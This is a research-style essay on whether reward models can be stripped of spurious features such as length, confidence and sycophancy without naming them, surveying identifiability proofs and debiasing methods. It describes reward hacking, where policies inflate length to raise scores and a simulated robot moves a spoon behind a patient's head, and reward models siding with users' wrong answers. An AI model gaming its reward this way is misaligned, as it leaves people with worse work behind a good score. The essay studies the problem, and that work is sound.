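# Whether spurious features can be removed from reward models without specifying what counts as spurious

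## What a reward model learns and what makes a feature spurious

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helps turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. This training produces too many responses for people to grade, so developers collect a smaller number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the responses.

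A reward model learns whatever predicts people's judgments. People tend to choose accurate answers, so it learns to score accuracy highly. If they also tend to choose long, confident or flattering answers, it learns to score those qualities highly too. A feature is any property of a response that a reward model can use. It is genuine if the developers want the reward to measure it, and spurious if it predicts people's choices but the developers don't want the reward to measure it. Developers have partial remedies for the spurious features they know about, but it is much less clear what they can do about the ones nobody has identified.

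### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two responses, and an annotator's choice between them. The annotator may be a paid worker, a domain expert or an ordinary user, and some datasets use forum upvotes or another model's output instead.

Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

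P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2))

Here r(y) is the score of response y to the given prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that an annotator prefers one response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

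The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the result. The data can therefore determine at most the difference in reward between two responses, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that even this requires assumptions. One is that no hidden trait of the annotators affects both the texts they see and the choices they make. This assumption easily fails when people judge answers to their own prompts. For instance, medical experts ask specialized questions and may also like technical answers more than other people do.

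Nothing in the formula refers to accuracy or helpfulness. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Suppose that 80% of winning responses are longer than the responses they beat. A reward model that only counts words will then predict the annotators' choices with 80% accuracy, without reading the prompt. Suppose also that every pair has one long and one short response. The model then minimizes its training loss by scoring long responses about 1.39 points above short ones, because σ(1.39) is about 0.8. This reduces the loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50, so the model beats guessing on both loss and accuracy.

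The damage occurs when developers train a policy, the language model whose responses the reward model scores. Training raises the policy's average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β) (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). With the word-counting reward, the odds of a long response over a short one grow by a factor of 4^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that is about a million, so a four-to-one tendency among annotators becomes a near certainty in the policy. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better by the intended standard.

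Real datasets lean less heavily towards length than the example does. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of human judgments of answers to open-ended questions (the WebGPT dataset), 59.6% of comparisons based on upvotes on technical forums, and 63.1% of synthetic dialogue preferences. Even so, when they trained a policy on the WebGPT reward model, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained once they compared responses of similar length. They also trained a policy on a reward that depended on length alone. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were themselves language models, which may favor length, so the near tie is weak evidence about quality. Singhal and colleagues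 also allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

That last concession matters, because people who call length spurious can mean quite different things by it.

In the statistical sense, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the annotators' choices does not hold in other data. For example, annotators might prefer longer answers when people ask for explanations but shorter ones when they ask for headlines. Anyone with both kinds of data can check this without a theory of why annotators choose as they do.

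In the causal sense, a feature is spurious if it does not influence the annotator's choice. For example, length is spurious if annotators care only about thoroughness and thorough answers happen to be long. One can test this by intervening on length, padding an answer with words that add nothing and checking whether the choice changes.

A feature is spurious in the normative sense when it influences annotators' choices but should not. For example, annotators pick a padded answer because they mistake it for a more careful one, although the developers wanted to reward actual care.

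Textbook statistics defines a spurious correlation as a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and useful for prediction, so a feature can be spurious causally without being spurious statistically. Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to generalize, which is the statistical sense. Others objected that a correlation was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80), or not one a human would use (53). These three objections are normative, so data alone can't settle them. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what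 a developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data.

Now suppose that length does sway annotators. The correlation will then hold wherever similar annotators judge, so more preference data of the same kind will not remove it. The padding experiment will confirm that length changes their choices. Length is then spurious only in the normative sense, and a method that discards unstable or non-causal features has no basis for removing it. I think much of the disagreement over automatic debiasing arises because a method can succeed completely under one sense of "spurious" and have no effect under another.

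A study of legal work shows how hard the senses of "spurious" are to separate in practice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, but the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers then regenerated the lower-quality documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Assuming that being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. This is fair evidence that length, or something that comes with it, affects lawyers' choices, although regenerating a document changes more than its word count. It doesn't settle whether length should affect those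 choices. Yang and colleagues caution against reading the figure as bias, because good legal work deals with edge cases and may have to be long.

Medicine offers a clearer case, because researchers there scored safety separately from preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers people preferred were systematically longer, even where they were no better on the qualities that matter for safety. The separate safety scores justify calling this a bias.

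Lamparth and colleagues formalize the normative idea. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. The true reward is what developers actually care about, and preference data do not contain it. Because of this, the argument goes, such data alone cannot fully separate spurious features from genuine ones. The argument applies well beyond length.

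### What counts as specifying the spurious

The most direct way to specify a spurious feature is to name it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) names five stylistic biases and measures each one, for example by counting characters or paragraph breaks. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and learns a correction for each. Given a new dataset, it picks the corrections that matter most there, without seeing which responses people preferred. This avoids choosing biases by hand for each dataset, but someone still has to write the list, and the method has no correction for a bias missing from it.

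A short list of spurious features can also cause problems. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length while training a policy, its responses got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

A second way to specify a spurious feature is to label each example. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes group labels that combine an example's class with its spurious attribute. For length bias in preference data, the equivalent would be to mark whether the longer response won in each pair. This takes more work than naming the bias, and somebody still has to name it first to know what to mark.

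Environment labels require less specification because they don't identify any features. An environment is a labeled part of the data, such as one group of annotators or one website, in which some correlations differ from those elsewhere. A method can then keep the features whose relationship to people's choices is the same in every environment. But whoever divides up the data decides which correlations can vary between environments. Bell and Wang point out that no model can generalize to every possible distribution, and that researchers rarely say which ones they have in mind.

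Finally, people can state what they intended. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do this for length. They ask only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same. People can also state their intent for a single comparison, as when a developer says which of two responses the reward should have favored.

A generic prior, by contrast, is an assumption about what genuine features look like in general, for example that they are simple. Using one doesn't require naming a bias or providing labels. The dispute is over whether such a prior can also remove spurious features.

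### Biases that reward models still show

Years of work on known biases have not removed them. Fein and colleagues tested five openly available reward models, four close to the state of the art and one older model based on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). They also added an expression of doubt to the start of correct answers, and tested whether a reward model that otherwise got a question right would favor a wrong answer when a user suggested it.

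| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers padded correct answer to wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
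| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model favors padding so strongly that it looks competent only when the correct answer is long. The four newer models have the opposite bias and give correct answers lower scores for being long. Their developers had correctly identified length as a problem and curated the training data to remove the preference for it, but they overcorrected. Fein and colleagues also found that all five models favor answers in certain positions in a list of options, and that the models' scores correlate weakly with how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models.

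*BiasReducer* adds a harder test, built from human votes, in which style favors the response people did not prefer. Five other reward models picked the preferred response only 33% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that these models tend to follow style when it conflicts with human preference. The test includes only such conflicts by design, so the result does not measure how often they arise in ordinary use.

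In each of these tests, somebody had thought of the bias beforehand. The open question is whether a training method can remove spurious features that nobody has thought of without also discarding genuine ones. One view is that preference data cannot support this, because the same choices fit more than one account of what people value. Others accept that the data are not enough on their own and propose adding an assumption, which may be that genuine features are simple, that a reward model should keep as little information as possible, that genuine features hold across annotators and settings, or that they depend on the prompt. Another proposal is to optimize a policy against the reward and see which features it pushes to extremes. A more modest one is to ask people for a little judgment rather than a full list of biases. All of these approaches have to deal with annotator biases that may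 be errors or preferences, tastes that only a few annotators hold, and features like length that are partly genuine.

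## The case that preference data alone cannot identify spurious features

Two accounts of how annotators choose can predict exactly the same preference data but differ on which features are spurious. A method that uses only the data then has no basis for choosing between them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both accounts predict it equally well. In statistical terms, the spurious features are not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data and the method's assumptions do not determine them uniquely. The argument for impossibility is that such pairs of accounts exist for a very wide range of data.

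### One dataset, two explanations

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) constructs an abstract example with two features and a label, which translates easily into preferences. Suppose every pair has a more accurate response and a longer response, which may be the same one. Half the pairs come from website A and half from website B, but nobody recorded each pair's source. In the pooled data, the preferred response is more accurate in 75% of pairs and longer in 85%.

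On one account, accuracy is the genuine feature. Annotators on both sites pick the more accurate response 75% of the time. The preferred response also happens to be longer in 80% of pairs on site A and 90% on site B, an average of 85%. Length and accuracy are unrelated among preferred responses, so 0.75 × 0.85, or 63.75%, of them are both longer and more accurate.

On the rival account, length is a genuine feature. Annotators on both sites pick the longer response 85% of the time, and the preferred response happens to be more accurate in 80% of pairs on site A and 70% on site B. Across both sites, the preferred response is both longer and more accurate in 0.85 × 0.75 of pairs, which is again 63.75%. The shares for the other three combinations of length and accuracy also match.

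| The preferred response is | Pooled data (both accounts) | Accuracy genuine: site A | Accuracy genuine: site B | Length genuine: site A | Length genuine: site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate and longer | 63.75% | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% |
| more accurate only | 11.25% | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% |
| longer only | 21.25% | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% |
| neither | 3.75% | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% |

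The accounts differ only in the columns for the separate sites, so a developer who knew where each pair came from could tell which account is right by counting how often each feature agrees with the choice at each site. If accuracy agrees 75% of the time at both sites while length moves from 80% to 90%, accuracy is the stable feature. If length stays at 85% while accuracy moves from 80% to 70%, the stable feature is length. Without the site labels, a million more pairs would only make the pooled column more precise.

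"Genuine" means causal here, since Lin and colleagues are looking for the features that directly influence the label. They call these features invariant because their relation to the label stays the same when other things change.

### Why the example generalizes

Lin and colleagues then prove that the example generalizes (Theorem 1). For any dataset that pools several environments and has both genuine and spurious features, another process generates exactly the same pooled data with a different set of genuine features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

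The proof builds the rival process by swapping roles. Suppose there is one genuine feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length.

1. Draw length first, with the same frequencies as in the data.
2. Look up how often each label occurs with that length, and draw the label with those odds. In the example, this means drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and preferring the longer response if the number is below 0.85.
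3. Look up how often the more accurate response has that combination of length and label, and draw accuracy with those odds, using a second random number.

The result has the same distribution as the original data because of the chain rule of probability:

P(length) × P(label | length) × P(accuracy | label, length) = P(accuracy, length, label)

In the new process, length influences the label directly, and accuracy is a by-product. If the original process has several genuine features, the proof swaps only one of them. The argument applies to any size of dataset and any kind of model, but it assumes that accuracy can be generated after the label, which matters a good deal for preference data.

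### A paired test with colored digits

Lin and colleagues also tested existing methods on both versions of the problem. CMNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits colored red or green. Its label follows shape 75% of the time, and color is a spurious feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The researchers built a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which the label follows color 85% of the time and shape is spurious. The CMNIST and MCOLOR training sets have the same pooled statistics. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it does much worse than guessing.

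| Method | Has environment labels | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the genuine feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Ordinary training relies mostly on color for both datasets because color is the better predictor, which works for MCOLOR but fails badly for CMNIST. Training accuracy was almost the same on the two (86.4% and 86.3%), so training gave no sign of the difference.

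EIIL has the opposite problem. It trains an ordinary model, infers environments from that model's errors, and keeps the features that are stable across those environments. This works if the ordinary model has learned the spurious feature, as it does on CMNIST. On MCOLOR the ordinary model learns the genuine feature, so EIIL discards it. Testing only on CMNIST would therefore suggest, wrongly, that EIIL finds genuine features without help.

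IRM looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. It does well on both datasets, but it uses environment labels that the other methods don't have. The experiment is small and artificial, and is mainly useful as a check on reported successes. A method that removes a spurious feature from one dataset may succeed only because its assumption suits that dataset, and running it on a mirrored version can test this.

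### How far the argument carries over to preferences

Preference data differ from the digits in that both responses exist before anyone chooses between them, so neither accuracy nor length can be a by-product of the choice. This rules out the rival process in the proof, if taken literally, and the simple version of the website example.

If accuracy alone affected annotators' choices, the more accurate response should still win 75% of the pairs in which it is the shorter one. In the table it wins 11.25 out of every 32.5 such pairs, or about 35%. So once we know that length came before the choice, the same data show that length, or something associated with it, affects which response annotators choose.

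The problem returns under the second possibility. Suppose annotators ignore length but care about thoroughness, which nobody has measured, and the longer response is more thorough in 95% of pairs, whatever its accuracy. Suppose also that they choose a response that is more accurate and more thorough 97.8% of the time, and one that is more accurate but less thorough 31.3% of the time. These numbers produce the same pooled column as before. Length doesn't influence anyone's choice, but a reward model that measures only accuracy and length will still learn to reward length.

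A reward model takes the whole response as input, so it might learn to detect thoroughness directly. The 5% of pairs in which the longer response is less thorough could then help it learn whether length or thoroughness matters. Without such pairs, the data could not distinguish between them.

Liu and colleagues prove that extreme case in *RRM*. They divide whatever drives a choice into a quality signal S, which depends on the prompt, and an artifact A, which depends only on the responses (length and formatting are examples). Their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish the hypothesis that A influences the choice from the hypothesis that it doesn't. The proof assumes that S and A are perfectly correlated, so that A is a rescaled version of S. For instance, if A always equals S in the data, a reward of 3S gives each response the same score as a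 reward of 2S + A, even though only the second rewards the artifact.

The proof covers only perfect correlation, and the words "not always" in the proposition reflect this. Real features rarely correlate perfectly. For example, some long answers are padded and some short ones are thorough. With enough such examples, a model can distinguish 3S from 2S + A. Liu and colleagues' remedy adds artificial comparisons that pair prompts with responses to other prompts, on the assumption that genuine quality depends on the prompt.

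The impossibility results are weaker for preference data than their wording suggests. A strict proof of impossibility requires features that always occur together, influences that the model cannot measure, or uncertainty about which variable came first. But developers who don't know which features are spurious usually can't check whether any of these conditions holds.

### Older results about finding features at all

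The argument so far assumes that the features are given and that the difficulty is deciding which of them matter. But a reward model starts with text and has to form its own features, and a separate line of research shows that these features are not identifiable either.

Nonlinear independent component analysis is the problem of recovering independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem generally has no unique solution. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result for disentanglement, learning a representation with a separate coordinate for each underlying factor in the data.

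Suppose accuracy and length are independent and follow the same normal distribution, centered on zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and follow that same distribution. A method that uses only the responses cannot determine whether the underlying factors are accuracy and length or these two blends. If it learns the blends, changing either one changes both accuracy and length. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many such sets of blends exist, with every factor mixed into every blend. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not resolve the ambiguity.

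Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the method's settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

These theorems concern unlabeled data, so they don't apply directly to reward models, which learn from annotators' choices. They do undermine the plan of letting a model discover the features of responses on its own and then discarding the bad ones, because the discovered features may not correspond to anything a person would want to keep or discard as a unit.

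Similar gaps appear elsewhere in reward learning, and some are easy to fix. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that give each response an average score and a spread, to represent disagreement among annotators. Pairwise choices alone cannot identify both quantities. Two additional yes-or-no labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for a higher threshold, are enough to identify them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback about an agent's behavior in one environment can leave its reward ambiguous. In a simple grid world, for example, one layout may rule out the paths that would distinguish two rewards, while another layout allows them.

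### What the theorem leaves open

Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that receive only pooled features and labels and make no further assumption about the process behind them. It does not rule out identifying genuine features with environment labels or, as they propose, with other information about each example's origin, such as its time or place. It also does not cover cases in which researchers know the order of events or control which responses annotators compare. Like methods that use environment labels, a guarantee for reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) relies on differences between environments, which it assumes are large enough to expose every spurious factor.

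A method without any of these can still succeed on some datasets. EIIL does well on CMNIST and should do well on other data that fit its assumption. The theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every dataset, and a test on the pooled data that would show which assumption fits. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their assumptions more openly, which is milder than concluding that removing unnamed spurious features is hopeless.

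### Overlap and controlled comparisons

The most direct reply is to collect data in which features come apart. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which the effect of a response's features on annotators' choices is identifiable. Besides the absence of hidden annotator traits that affect both the texts and the choices, they require that:

- the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make for that prompt and pair of responses;
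- a set of underlying features captures everything about the text that affects the reward;
- every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

The last condition, known as overlap or positivity, is easy to violate. For instance, complete answers are seldom short, and questions about work seldom get informal replies. If no answers in the data are both short and complete, no analysis can separate the value of completeness from the value of length. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so data that violate one of them may still be informative, particularly if they come from several environments.

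Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when overlap is poor but not absent. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as 25% truthfulness and 75% instruction-following. They then trained reward models on subsets in which the two ratings were more or less correlated. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on new examples with the same correlation, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the ratings were negatively correlated, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this problem is not unusual.

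The researchers attribute the decline to limited data, since every combination of ratings still occurred and unlimited data would have solved the problem. The distinction is fair but of limited help to a developer with a fixed budget. Their second experiment came closer to a real failure of overlap. Some simulated annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often each group judged the kind of prompt that went with its goal. When each group judged only that kind, all three reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched prompts. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts.

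Robotics researchers had already found that a reward model can look excellent and still rely on the wrong features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They used a known true reward to choose the preferred option in each comparison, so there were no human biases to learn.

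| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have favored moving it closer to the mouth. These are the same until the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot learned to move it behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant features such as joint angles greatly improved the robot's behavior. It also slightly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the data contained some evidence that those features were spurious, which the reward model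 had not used.

Tien and colleagues recommend broader data coverage and asking annotators about the cases that would separate the candidate features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to annotators at random, generating pairs of responses that differ in one factor, and asking annotators for their reasons. Another set of simulated robot tasks provides some evidence that asking for reasons helps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard methods soon stopped improving with more comparisons, while a method that also used stated reasons kept improving.

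These suggestions differ in how much people must specify. Random assignment requires no list of biases, but varying one factor at a time does, because somebody has to choose which factor to vary and can't design an experiment for a bias that nobody has thought of.

Even perfect controlled comparisons show only what influences annotators' choices, so they cannot establish whether a feature is spurious in the normative sense. Comparing annotators doesn't always help either. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a spurious factor looks just like a genuine one if every annotator relies on it.

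### Assuming which correlation is stronger

Another reply is to keep the pooled data and add an assumption about how strongly features correlate with the label. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for graphs, networks of nodes and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The task is to classify a graph by one part of it, while another part happens to correlate with the label.

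Chen and colleagues first prove a version of the impossibility result for graphs, then propose two assumptions to avoid it. The first is that the relation between each spurious part and the label varies between at least two environments. The second is that, in every environment, the genuine and spurious parts differ in how strongly they correlate with the label. They write that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

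Assuming that the two features differ in strength and that the spurious one varies between sites is not enough to identify the spurious feature, at least as these assumptions are stated. If accuracy is the genuine feature, it agrees with the choice 75% of the time on both sites, while length agrees 80% of the time on one site and 90% on the other. If length is the genuine feature, it agrees 85% of the time on both sites, while accuracy agrees 80% of the time on one and 70% on the other. Both accounts satisfy the assumptions and produce the same pooled data, so any method will give the same answer for both. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the genuine feature is the stronger or the weaker one.

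Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, is meant to work without this knowledge. It trains an ordinary model, separates the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and looks for the part of the graph that relates to the label in the same way in both groups. Their proof that this works also assumes that the spurious parts in one group are unrelated to those in the other once the label is known. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, and no one can confirm it from pooled data without knowing which parts are spurious.

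GALA nevertheless performed well in experiments. On artificial graphs where the genuine correlation had a strength of 0.7 and the spurious one 0.9, it reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. When the genuine correlation was the stronger one, at 0.8 against 0.6, GALA reached 84.3% and ordinary training 77.3%. But no two of the four artificial datasets were mirror images of each other, as CMNIST and MCOLOR are. The researchers also selected models using validation data in which they had deliberately weakened the spurious correlation, so the selection used information about which correlation was spurious.

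For reward models, the assumption would have to be that biases predict annotators' choices either better or worse than genuine qualities do, and neither is obviously true in general. Length was only a weak predictor in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, so a rule that treats the strongest predictor as spurious could easily keep length and remove something that people value. The opposite rule, which keeps the strongest predictor, would keep length in any dataset where annotators rely on it heavily.

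## The case for preferring simple features, or for distrusting them

A feature can be easy to learn without being a good predictor. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls these two properties availability and predictivity. Predictivity is the share of examples in which a feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, and it has no agreed mathematical definition. Length is highly available, since a model only has to count, but it was a weak predictor of people's choices in the real preference datasets described earlier.

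Researchers disagree about whether a feature's availability is a reason to trust it. Some follow Occam's razor and treat the simplest rule that fits the data as the most likely to be right. Others distrust whatever feature a network learns first, and train the network harder on the examples that this feature gets wrong. Both assumptions are generic priors, because neither requires researchers to name a bias.

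### Simple rules as the best explanation

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make Occam's razor precise with the principle of minimum description length. The best rule is the one that lets you write down the labels in the fewest bits, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that correct its predictions. On average, this means choosing the rule p that minimizes

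L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is how many more bits per example the rule needs than a perfect model of the data would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule that counts words takes 100 bits to describe and a rule that judges thoroughness takes 10,100, but judging thoroughness saves 0.1 bits per comparison. Counting words then gives the shorter total up to 100,000 comparisons, and judging thoroughness gives the shorter total after that. More data can therefore displace a shortcut. It can also do harm by favoring an even more complicated rule, which might identify the environment an example came from and use the correlations specific to it. That rule predicts the training data best but may fail in a new environment.

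Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits that carried an unreliable color and a complicated watermark specific to each environment. They used estimated description lengths to predict the dataset sizes at which networks would switch from one feature to another. The correlation between the predictions and what the networks did was 0.976. This is good evidence for the theory on a small artificial task, but each candidate rule in that task used a separate feature, and real features overlap.

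Occam's razor favors keeping length as a feature in a reward model when data are scarce, because length is so simple to describe. More data may eventually remove it if length is only a proxy for thoroughness, but not if annotators actually respond to length. A theorem also shows that simplicity alone cannot separate people's preferences from their errors.

### What networks learn first

Another problem with the razor is that networks can prefer simple features even when better ones are available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on these datasets relied entirely on the simple feature,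 even when there were 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features made no difference to the networks' predictions, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance.

In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. So the preference for simplicity lowered accuracy even on new data of the same kind.

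Simple features aren't necessarily spurious. Shah and colleagues suggest that they are only as a hypothesis, which their experiments don't test. What counts as simple also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that joined a digit to a photograph, either of which predicted the label. Changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, could steer a network towards the digit or the photograph. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that different tasks benefit from different strengths of simplicity bias.

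### Training on a biased model's mistakes

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, based a training method on distrust of easy features. They began with colored digits, where 99% of the training examples of each digit had that digit's typical color. A network trained to recognize the digits scored 50.3% when color and digit no longer went together, while one trained on unbiased data scored 96.4%. A network trained to recognize the colors scored 99.97%, although the correlation was the same. Nam and colleagues concluded that a correlation does damage only when the unwanted feature is easier to learn than the wanted one. When it is, networks first fit the examples that follow the unwanted feature.

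Their method, also called Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side.

1. The biased network concentrates on examples it already finds easy. Its loss multiplies each example's usual influence on training by p^q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This amplifies whatever it learned first.
2. The debiased network gives each example the weight loss_B / (loss_B + loss_D), where loss_B is the biased network's loss on that example and loss_D is its own.

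Suppose that, on preference data, the biased network has learned to favor longer responses and the debiased one still gives each response in a pair a 50% probability. A pair where the biased network gives 90% probability to the recorded choice gets a weight of 0.13, and a pair where it gives 10% gets 0.77. A win for the shorter response would then count almost six times as much as a win for the longer one.

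When 99.5% of the training digits had their typical color, the method raised accuracy on unbiased data from 35.3% to 63.4%. The method depends heavily on the first network being thoroughly biased. With 99% of digits typically colored, the full method reached 74.0% accuracy, but replacing the biased network with an ordinary one reduced this to 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know whether a dataset's bias is the easy kind, which they call a yes/no type of knowledge.

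Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) simplified the idea in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on data that repeat those examples many times. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match. Waterbirds on land made up about 1% of the training images but 19% of the first model's errors. Accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background a model handles worst, rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. A method that used group labels for every training image reached 91.4%.

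### Turning mistakes into environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), use a first model's behavior to invent the environment labels that a dataset lacks. They start from a requirement that methods with real environment labels also use. Examples that look the same to the model should have the same average label in every environment:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e1] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e2]

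Here y is the label, Φ(x) is what the model extracts from example x, h is any value it can take, and e1 and e2 are environments. EIIL has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually in the ordinary way.
2. Keep it fixed, and divide the training examples into two environments that make it violate the requirement as much as possible.
3. Train a new model to satisfy the requirement across those environments.

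Proposition 1 in their paper describes when this should work. If the label agrees with the spurious feature more often in some environments than in others, a reference model that uses only the spurious feature violates the requirement as much as possible. The most revealing division for such a model puts the examples where the label agrees with the spurious feature in one environment and the rest in the other.

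The earlier example of pairs from two websites shows how this can help or backfire. In the pooled data, the longer response wins 85% of pairs and the more accurate one wins 75%. If the reference model has learned length, EIIL separates the pairs that the longer response won from those it lost. Length then agrees with every choice in one environment and none in the other, while accuracy agrees with 75% in both, so the new model keeps accuracy and discards length. If the reference model has learned accuracy, EIIL divides the pairs by accuracy. Length then agrees with 85% of choices in both environments, so the new model keeps length and discards accuracy.

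Creager and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied the share of randomly flipped labels in a colored-digit dataset. With more than 20% flipped, shape became a worse predictor than color, ordinary training learned color, and EIIL did at least as well as a method with real environment labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, ordinary training learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every level when given a reference model built to use color, but building that model required specifying the spurious feature. EIIL fails on Lin and colleagues' mirrored dataset for the same reason, and they point out that Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice also need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature.

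### Genuine features that are easy to learn

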